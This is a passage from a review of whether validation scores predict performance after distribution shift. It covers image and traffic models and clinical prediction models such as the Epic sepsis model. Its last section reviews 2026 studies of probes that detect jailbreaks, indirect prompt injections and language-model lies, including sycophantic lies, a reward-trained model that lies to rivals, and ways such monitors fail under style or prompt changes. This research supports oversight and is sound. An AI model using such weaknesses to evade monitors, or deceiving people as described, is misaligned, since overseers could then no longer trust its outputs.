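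One of the ten methods in ODP-Bench provides indirect evidence on whether source scores predict target scores, which the benchmark doesn't test directly. The method comes from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), which found that when the rates at which pairs of models agree in the source and the target lie on a line, the models' accuracies do too. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the method can use it to estimate the accuracy line. Where accuracy does not follow a line, the method has little basis for an estimate.

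For models trained on CIFAR or ImageNet, the method's ranking correlated above 0.7 with the true ranking on 12 of 14 target datasets. For models trained on other data, it did so on 8 of 15. The failures included both sets of patient images, with correlations of −0.64 for Camelyon17 and −0.53 for the hardest subgroup of chest X-rays in CheXpert. This suggests that the usual benchmarks make the relation between source scores and scores elsewhere look more dependable than it is, although a method can also fail because of its own flaws.

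The size of a shift is not enough to tell whether rankings persist. Yu and colleagues found that one method got worse as image corruption became more severe. But on ObjectNet, where accuracy falls sharply, the agreement method's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking.

### Four models that predict traffic

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, tested whether rankings persist in a different field, predicting where road users will move next. They took about 45,000 traffic scenes from one dataset and split them in four ways, always with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. One split was random. The others held out:

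- the scenes with the most road users irrelevant to the self-driving car, which they removed from the test scenes;
- the scenes most relevant to safety;
- scenes with unusual road layouts.

The table gives each model's validation error, followed by its test error. The error is the distance in metres between the best of six predicted end points and the true one, plus a penalty for low confidence.

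| Model | Random | Irrelevant road users | Safety | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.79, 2.81 | 2.90, 3.49 | 2.59, 2.85 | 3.20, 3.45 |
| AutoBot | 3.21, 3.20 | 3.32, 4.04 | 3.46, 4.04 | 3.22, 4.15 |
| MTR | 3.84, 3.84 | 3.75, 4.55 | 3.70, 4.03 | 3.77, 4.05 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.75, 4.79 | 4.88, 6.02 | 4.30, 4.63 | 4.34, 5.06 |

Validation scores predicted test scores very well under the random split but overstated performance under the other three. The best and worst models in validation were also the best and worst in testing under all four splits. AutoBot and MTR swapped ranks under two of the shifts, though their scores differed by only 0.01 in the safety test.

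The road-layout test shows that models with nearly equal validation errors can perform very differently after a shift. Wayformer and AutoBot had validation errors of 3.20 and 3.22, but Wayformer's error rose by 8% on the new layouts and AutoBot's by 29%. Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences to the shifts, but they trained each model only once per split. Given D'Amour and colleagues' results, some of the differences could just as well be due to the random seed.

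The choice of measure affected the ranking more than the shifts did. When the models were ranked by how often their predictions came too close to another road user, the order was the same in validation and testing under every split. But AutoBot came first by this measure, and Wayformer did worse than a naive model that had no information about the map or the other road users.

The models whose performance dropped least under the shifts were mostly not the best performers. The naive model's error fell by 4% on the unusual road layouts, many of which were straight, but was still more than twice Wayformer's. A buyer who judged robustness only by how little performance drops would have chosen the naive model.

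### Which shifts occur in use

Miller and colleagues argue that if a line holds for one shift, it is reasonable to expect one for similar shifts. They can point to the satellite images, where the shift in years and regions was real and the line still fitted closely. A developer who faces that kind of shift has good reason to pick the model with the best source score.

Their theory also indicates when this should fail. In a simplified setting with linear classifiers, they prove that a line appears if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. A test set rebuilt by the original procedure may come close to meeting that condition, but data from a new hospital with different slide staining may not, because some of the models may rely on the staining.

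The disagreement is therefore about which kind of change deployed models usually encounter. Counting the benchmarks on each side can't resolve it, because the benchmarks are not a random sample of the changes that occur in practice.

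## Clinical studies: prediction models tried on new patients

Medical researchers have tested prediction models on patients from other trials, other hospitals and later years, and have compared the results with the models' internal scores. These comparisons provide some direct evidence about the changes that occur when models are used in practice.

### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which people with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks of treatment. They used five international trials that had compared antipsychotic drugs with a placebo and measured symptoms on the same scale. Two trials covered adults with chronic illness, and the other three covered people in their first episode, older adults and teenagers, respectively. Of the 1,962 patients enrolled,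 1,513 had the necessary data.

The 217 predictors included symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and whether the patient received the drug. The model was an elastic net, a regression that shrinks its coefficients and can set some to zero. For each trial, Chekroud and colleagues tried 400 combinations of the model's two settings and chose the best by ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times. They then compared four ways of testing the models. A balanced accuracy of 0.50 is chance level.

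| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Tests significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Each of the other trials | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| One trial left out, training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The training score was 18 points higher than the score in other trials, and cross-validation removed 12 of those points. The cross-validated score of 0.60 was still ten points above chance, while the score in other trials was only four points above. The 0.60 may also be slightly too high, because Chekroud and colleagues chose the settings on the same folds. The pattern was similar for three other definitions of improvement and for random forests.

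The models' cross-validated scores averaged 0.60, and two of the five models were indistinguishable from chance. These results were already reason to doubt that the models were useful, so the study is not an example of excellent cross-validation results followed by poor performance on new patients. The scores don't fit the abstract's statement that the models predicted outcomes "with high accuracy" within their own trials, or the University of Cologne's press release, *Clinical predictive models created by AI are accurate but study-specific*, which calls the predictions very accurate.

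The abstract's other claim, that the models did no better than chance outside their own trials, is also a little too strong. The models scored above chance in five of the 25 tests on other trials, and some of the other tests were too small to detect a slight advantage. In the trial of older adults, for example, only 24 patients went into remission, so the margin of error is more than 11 points.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons for the poor results:

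- The patients may differ too much between trials, since a diagnosis of schizophrenia covers many stages of illness. However, the models did little better between the most similar trials.
- The trials may not have collected enough data or the right kind. For example, they had no information on patients' social circumstances, which had helped to predict outcomes in earlier research.
- Outcomes may depend on how a trial recruits and treats its patients. These features are the same for everybody in a trial, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn their effects.

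### Too many predictors for too few patients

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues argue in the 2024 preprint *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models* that the second reason is the main one. Beyond a certain point, adding predictors makes a model worse because it picks up more chance patterns than real ones. They used only 33 predictors but 4,634 patients from 18 placebo-controlled trials, and reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.64. On 1,463 patients from trials that compared active drugs, the average was 0.67.

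These results suggest that treatment response is more predictable than the first study implied. They don't show why, because Hieronymus and colleagues changed the number of patients, the number of predictors and the type of model all at once.

A shortage of data also cannot easily explain why scores were lower on the left-out trials than in cross-validation. The models tested on a left-out trial used the same predictors and trained on at least 1,032 patients, while the cross-validated models trained on at most 433. Differences between the trials probably contributed to the drop, along with any upward bias in the cross-validated score of 0.60.

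Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, obtained better results with only two trials, training a model on each and testing it on the other. (Two of them had also worked on the study by Chekroud and colleagues.) One trial provided data on 594 people with established schizophrenia, 30.5% of whom were in remission after three months. The other provided data on 323 people in their first episode, 67.8% of whom were in remission.

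| Model trained on | Balanced accuracy in cross-validation (%) | Balanced accuracy in the other trial (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Established schizophrenia | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| First episode | 62.4 | 65.7 |

Cross-validation overestimated how well one remission model would perform in the other trial and underestimated the other model's performance, but both estimates were reasonably close. But when Coutts and colleagues used the same patients and predictors to predict whether symptoms would fall by at least 25%, neither model worked in the other trial. The remission models may have done better because remission means having few symptoms at the end, which is more likely for people who start with few. That relationship may hold in any trial. Coutts and colleagues' checks suggest that it explains some, but not all, of the remission models' success.

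### A pneumonia model that could recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured internal performance on patients from the training hospitals whose X-rays were not used in training. The table gives the AUCs.

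| Training data | Held-out patients, same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Not applicable | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined images, but 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images. The combined score was higher than either hospital's score because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images.

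In the combined data, the pairs of images behind the AUC, one with pneumonia and one without, divide as follows:

- In 73%, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these right.
- In 25%, both images come from the same hospital. The rule can only guess, so it gets half of them right.
- In the remaining 2%, the rule is wrong.

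The rule's AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2 = 0.86, even though the rule uses no sign of disease. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images.

A network can follow this rule if it can tell where an image was taken. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it misidentified the source of only 14 of 30,450 images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied partly on the labels that mark left and right on an X-ray.

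They then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered by sampling 10,000 patients from each hospital and varying each hospital's rate while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network used the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, so its internal score rose but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

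The combined network did better in Indiana than the fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 suggests. Its AUC there was higher than that of either single-hospital network and about the same as its AUC within Mount Sinai. Much of the fall occurred because comparisons between images from different hospitals had raised the internal score. Random folds of the combined images would have included the same comparisons. Scoring each hospital separately would have better predicted the Indiana result, although the AUCs from Indiana are imprecise because it had only 39 images with pneumonia.

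This explanation does not apply to the losses of 0.055 and 0.085 between NIH and Mount Sinai, because each of those networks trained on data from only one hospital. Some of the loss may come from the labels, since different software extracted them from the radiologists' reports at each hospital.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC in independent tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

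According to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, one possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so such a model can partly repeat their judgement instead of warning them.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Its internal AUCs were 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, and its AUC was close to or above that range at all four. To compare the systems, they set the cut-off at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

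| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis (%) | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |

The second version beat the first at all four systems, where the first version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But all four had adjusted the second version before the test, so these results don't show how it would do at a hospital that had not. They are closer to a test on later patients from the same source. Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the system.

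AUC alone did not show how useful the alerts would be. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Sites also needed different cut-offs to catch the same share of cases. Catching 60% required a cut-off score of 37 at Emory but 14 in Michigan.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

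### Internal estimates that held up

In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared internal estimates of model performance with later performance. They trained random forests to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, using 9.6 million visits to seven American health systems between 2009 and 2014. They tested the models on 3.8 million visits to the same systems between 2015 and 2017.

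| Internal method | Internal AUC | AUC on later visits |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Training on half of the patients, testing on the rest | 0.846 | 0.814 |
| Bootstrap correction | 0.878 | 0.811 |

Cross-validation came closest, although the patients and their records had changed. For example, the share of visits by people with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, had risen from 4.2% to 11.0%, and the share of visits with a recent depression questionnaire on record from 13.5% to 43.3%.

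The bootstrap correction fits models to resampled data and tests them on the original data to estimate how much a model's training score overstates its performance. Each resample contains about 63% of the original cases, so each test includes cases used to fit the model. Coley and colleagues think this is why the correction was too small for random forests, which can fit their training data very closely. In the lymphoma simulation described earlier, by contrast, the bootstrap estimate was too low.

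Cross-validation was less accurate in estimating the suicide rate among flagged patients, overestimating it by about a third for the 10% of visits with the highest predicted risk. Most of that error arose because the rate of suicide within 90 days had fallen from 24 to 19 per 100,000 visits, a change that no internal method could have accounted for.

The suicide study used data from new years but not from new health systems. Jonkman, Colpo and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a clinical prediction model for the onset of functional decline*, tested their model in different countries. They followed 2,560 people aged 65 to 75 in Germany, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands who could all manage everyday activities such as dressing and climbing stairs. After three or four years, 22.3% had some difficulty with these activities. The model used ten predictors, including age, grip strength, walking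 speed and chronic diseases. The test was leave-one-source-out, with each country as a source.

| Test country | C statistic (here the same as AUC) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.698 | 0.949 |
| Britain | 0.691 | 0.757 |
| Italy | 0.720 | 0.966 |
| Netherlands | 0.740 | 1.215 |

The C statistics are close to 0.719, the internal estimate from all four countries. Treating the four as a random sample of similar studies gives a 95% prediction interval of about 0.63 to 0.79 for the C statistic in a fifth study. The predicted risks were less consistent. A calibration slope below 1 means that they were too extreme, as in Britain, and a slope above 1 means that they were not extreme enough.

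Several choices made this test easier than using the model in a new country. Jonkman and colleagues selected the ten predictors using all four datasets, so each test set had already influenced the model. They also kept only the questions about daily activities common to all four studies, and measured walking speed relative to the average in each study. They still call for validation on completely independent data.

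### Why average scores can hide a decline

Several recent systematic reviews, which combine results from many models, report similar internal and external performance. The table below draws on *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy* (2026), *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (2025), *Performance of prediction models for delayed union and nonunion after fracture* (2026) and *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* (2026), on a severe form of facial pain.

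| What the models predict | Average internal AUC (95% interval) | Average external AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor bowel preparation | 0.76 (0.73 to 0.79) | 0.72 (0.68 to 0.76) |
| Course of ulcerative colitis | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.96) | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.95) |
| Slow or failed fracture healing | 0.72 (0.41 to 0.90) | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.86) |
| Return of facial pain after surgery | 0.81 (0.74 to 0.87) | 0.83 (0.80 to 0.86) |

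Average performance was higher in external than in internal validation in three of the four reviews. The two averages mostly come from different models, so the difference does not show that models usually improve on new patients. Only six of the 30 studies of ulcerative colitis reported both kinds of validation, and the external average for facial pain is based on two studies.

Selection can hide a real decline. Suppose 50 models have an internal AUC of 0.85 and another 50 have 0.70, and every one of them loses 0.05 on new patients. The internal average is 0.775. If researchers test all of the better models externally but only ten of the weaker ones, the external average is

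(50 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.65) / 60 = 0.775

The averages are identical even though every model got worse. Selection can instead lower the external average if independent researchers choose to test models they already doubt. A fair comparison needs the internal and external scores of the same models, including those whose developers never tried them elsewhere.

Many models have no external score. Coutts and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric prediction models that found most had never been tested on external data. *Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia* (2026) reviewed models that predict low blood pressure and found one truly external validation. The AUC in that validation was 0.654, while internal AUCs for other models ranged from 0.68 to 0.95.

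Tests called "external" also vary in difficulty. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (2026) found two external validations among 13 reports. One model had an AUC of 0.970 on later patients at the same institution, and another had an AUC of 0.758 at an independent hospital. According to the review, the two figures should not be compared directly.

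### One successful test elsewhere

Chekroud and colleagues conclude that people should be sceptical of any prediction model without an independent validation sample. The suicide study suggests that this is too strict for a model that will be used only in the health systems that supplied its data, if the developers can test it on later patients. Chekroud and colleagues themselves suggest such tests as a practical option.

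One independent sample may not be enough to validate a model that will be used at other sites. Epic's first model reached 0.83 in one study, and a hospital that had read only that study could reasonably have called the model externally validated. Another hospital might have got 0.47. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each institution test the second version on its own patients, even though it did well at all four systems.

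Local testing is easier for large institutions. Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, enough to estimate the AUC to within about 0.01. Indiana had only 39 images of pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the combined network's AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

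## Language-model studies: detectors of deception and malicious prompts

A hospital can test a prediction model on next year's patients, but developers who want to detect attacks on a language model, or lies it tells, often have no comparable sample because the cases they most want to catch may be unlike any they have collected. Several studies from 2026 have therefore held out whole datasets, or changed how they produced the test examples, and compared the results with scores on data from the original source.

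Many of these detectors are linear probes. A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens, and at each of its layers it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, there are 32 layers and each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. It multiplies each number h by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and flags the text if the total exceeds a cut-off:

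score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

Training sets only the probe's weights and constant, usually by logistic regression, so it takes little compute and leaves the language model unchanged.

A probe used for safety needs to work on attacks that nobody has written yet and on lies told outside experiments. Cross-validation with random folds does not test this kind of robustness.

### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

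In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in e-mails or other material that a model reads. Fomin trained probes on the activations of four language models and tested the probes both with ordinary five-fold cross-validation and by leaving out one whole dataset at a time.

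| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole datasets held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row give a gap of 16.9 points.) A separate test set did not reveal the problem either. The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on it because the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

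The make-up of the benchmark suggests a cause. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. In those eleven, recognising the dataset reveals the label, much as recognising the hospital helped to predict pneumonia. Suppose a rule identifies each prompt's dataset and ranks prompts by the share of malicious prompts in it. All the possible pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt then divide as follows:

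- In 96.4%, the rule ranks the malicious prompt higher.
- In 2.0%, both prompts come from the same dataset, so the rule can only guess.
- In 1.6%, the rule ranks the benign prompt higher.

The rule's AUC is 0.964 + 0.020/2 = 0.974, although it uses no sign of an attack. A probe could come close to this rule because the datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier that Fomin trained to identify the dataset from the same Llama activations was right 89.1% of the time.

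If single-class datasets were the whole explanation, there should be no gap on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Six datasets have their own test sets, which allows a comparison:

| Dataset | Malicious (%) | Accuracy, same dataset in training (%) | Accuracy, whole dataset held out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
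| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |

Accuracy fell by 25 and 18 points on two of the four mixed datasets but hardly at all on the other two. Small differences mean little because the two accuracy columns use different prompts from each dataset. Fomin also reports an average gap of 12.5 points over five mixed datasets, excluding a sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious. With BIPIA included, the reported gap is 41.1 points. That figure cannot be for the main Llama probe because, given its held-out accuracies, its gap would be at most 26 points even if its cross-validated accuracy were perfect. The 12.5-point gap may therefore also come from a different version of the probe, but the table supports the same conclusion.

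A mixed dataset can have shortcuts of its own, for example if its malicious prompts share a format. Fomin searched for shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given prompt. A feature counted as a shortcut if leaving out some dataset cut its weight in the classifier by more than half. For Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features met this criterion. But removing all 14 lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

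Fomin tried seven remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the types of attack, and training a network to discard information about which dataset a prompt came from. None of them closed the gap, and their effects on held-out accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The worst remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of injections and lowered it by 34.4 on another. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, which suggests that the information that identifies datasets overlaps with the information that identifies attacks.

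### How useful a held-out AUC of 0.912 is

An AUC of 0.912 is far above chance, and part of the fall from 0.996 may not reflect worse detection. The held-out figure pools scores from 17 classifiers, each trained with a different dataset left out. If some classifiers give generally higher scores than others, the pooled AUC is lower even when each classifier ranks its held-out dataset well. The best cut-off did vary widely, from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another.

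Fomin also compared the probe with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, setting the probe's cut-off to match LlamaGuard's false-alarm rate of 3.0% on benign prompts. On datasets held out of the probe's training, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections, compared with LlamaGuard's 27.4%. LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, compared with the probe's 63.9%.

These rates could still produce many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are indirect injections, the probe would detect about 60 of them but also flag about 3,000 benign prompts, so only about 2% of its alerts would be correct. With a stricter cut-off that flagged 0.4% of benign prompts, it detected 20.5% of indirect injections.

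Results also differ widely between datasets, which the average does not show. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in the output of software tools, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. A new deployment may also differ from the training data more than one held-out dataset does. When Fomin held out both datasets of harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Fomin points out that none of these tests measures robustness to attackers who study the detector and adapt.

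### Deception probes and changes of style

Researchers often train a deception probe by giving a language model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied a standard probe of this type to ten datasets covering different kinds of deception, with an average AUC of 0.689. When they trained a probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. An analyst who saw only these within-dataset scores could easily conclude that deception detection was solved.

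Natarajan and colleagues matched probes to specific types of deception, such as concealment and lying under pressure, by writing instructions for each type. Using the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, but they picked these probes by their test results. A single probe chosen on separate examples averaged 0.721.

A probe that performs well on held-out data can fail when the writing style changes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, instructed four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to answer 1,000 factual questions both honestly and falsely. Probes trained on these answers had AUCs of at least 0.998 on held-out answers. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight different styles, such as those of a pirate or a formal academic. The average AUC fell to 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485, in order of increasing model size. Kumar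 suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which changes their activations more.

Adding answers in four of the styles to the training data seemed to fix the problem. On the other four styles, which were new to the probe, the average AUC was 0.979 for the 4-billion model and 0.983 for the 27-billion model. Kumar concludes that the collapse was entirely due to narrow training data. But the second experiment with the largest model also used a different layer, and that made a bigger difference:

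| Probe for the 27-billion model | AUC, ordinary answers | Average AUC, four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 27, trained on ordinary answers | 0.993 | 0.485 |
| Layer 34, trained on ordinary answers | 1.000 | 0.921 |
| Layer 34, trained on ordinary answers and four other styles | 1.000 | 0.983 |

The varied training data added only 0.062 of the total gain of 0.498. The rest came from the change of layer or from some other difference between the two experiments. Even without varied training, the probe for the 4-billion-parameter model also did better in the second experiment, and Kumar mentions no change of layer there. The first two probes perform almost identically on ordinary answers. D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem with image classifiers that had equal scores on the source data but differed greatly under distribution shift.

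### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

Kumar's models did not always lie when told to. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers may have been correct. In the two models that Kumar checked, the probes detected these answers as well as they detected the real lies, with AUCs of at least 0.998 for both. This suggests that the probes were detecting the instruction to deceive, which could be useful for some purposes but is a different task from detecting false answers.

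von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the two. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models, which had answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed the label. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, which removed that clue.

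In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth would rank the wrong answer above the correct one. The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Prompt reveals the label | Same prompt for both answers | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
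| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Some of the earlier probes still performed well when the prompt no longer revealed the label, while others fell below chance. All but one failed the obedience test, and that one scored far below chance in other tests, so it was probably not detecting truth either.

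The new probe's training data include questions that the model has been told to answer wrongly, each paired with both the right and the wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the data this way to keep the probe from confusing the two, so the perfect score in the last column does not surprise them. The 0.976 is more informative, because the training data contained none of the characters. The researchers expect other confusions to remain. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

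### Why perfect validation cannot identify what a probe measures

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reduces the problem to a simple game. A language model knows a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the answer that the game requires are always the same. Training a probe to detect either one therefore uses identical labels and produces an identical classifier. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so

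AUC for the true value + AUC for the required answer = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model then lied to rivals every time. A probe trained to detect the true value on ally rounds had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival rounds. Someone might conclude from this that the model had hidden or erased the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of round had an AUC of 1.000, so the information was still there. (The second probe had about twice as much training data, and the game's prompt states the secret value, so the probe may simply have read a copy of it.)

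In another experiment, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B both classified every held-out ally round correctly, but on the same rival rounds one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. No amount of cross-validation on ally rounds could have shown which probe would do better on rival rounds.

### Perfect transfer between subjects

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports apparently strong evidence of robustness. Nyoma had a small Qwen model answer truthfully and falsely about 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUC of 1.000 on each of the other two.

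Leaving out a subject tests whether a probe depends on the subject matter. However, every lie followed the same role-play prompt, which invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A probe that only detected the role-play prompt would also score 1.000 in every subject. Nyoma warns of this in the paper and says the result needs cautious interpretation.

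The sample is also small. A probe that caught all 12 lies in a subject at a fixed cut-off could still miss up to 22% of similar lies, by the same calculation as for a perfect record in five sources.

Later in the paper, Nyoma varied the prompt, eliciting lies by role-play or a bluffing game, and tested probes on families of language models other than those used in training. To make activations comparable between families, Nyoma described each one by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. The average AUC was 0.933 on a new family with the same kind of prompt, 0.821 on a new family with a different kind, and 0.873 on the same family with a different kind. The probes therefore depended partly on the kind of prompt but still worked fairly well when it changed.

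Prompt length is another possible explanation, because the prompts for lies were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between two of the model families still worked, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfers involving the third family, Phi-3, mostly failed, and one AUC fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. Nyoma could not tell whether those transfers had depended on length or whether the padding itself disrupted Phi-3.

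### Lies that nobody requested

In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the model to lie or to play a character who would lie. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, included lies that the model was not instructed to tell. They asked a model science questions, then asked them again after a supposed expert had stated an answer. If the model changed its answer to agree with the expert, they counted this as a sycophantic lie.

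Ying and colleagues also trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In five-fold cross-validation, every probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement. The probes also worked well on each other's data, but they did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, with AUCs of about 0.55. They failed in the same way when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that test, the researchers counted true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation.

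A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each kind. This is good evidence that broader training can help, and that the lack of a common signal in the activations did not cause the earlier failures. But the joint probe was trained on examples of each kind of lie, so its success does not show how well it would do on a new kind. Ying and colleagues found that a probe's similarity to one trained on the target data explains almost all of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98). Measuring that similarity requires labelled examples from the target, so a developer cannot use it to predict how a probe will do on lies that nobody has collected.

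Jayabahu's reward-trained model also lied without being told to, although its training rewarded lying under exactly specified conditions. When Jayabahu made the game harder by requiring the model to infer the secret value, none of the models tested deceived reliably.

None of these studies tested a probe on deception that a model had developed in pursuit of its own aims. Such examples are hard to collect. Kumar planned a dataset of models deliberately underperforming on tests but dropped it because the models rarely complied. Nyoma applied social pressure to a model on 27 facts it knew, and the model gave in on one. Researchers also have to establish what a model would otherwise have answered before they can label an answer a lie. Kumar thinks a definitive test would need naturally occurring deception, with no system prompt to reveal which answers are lies.
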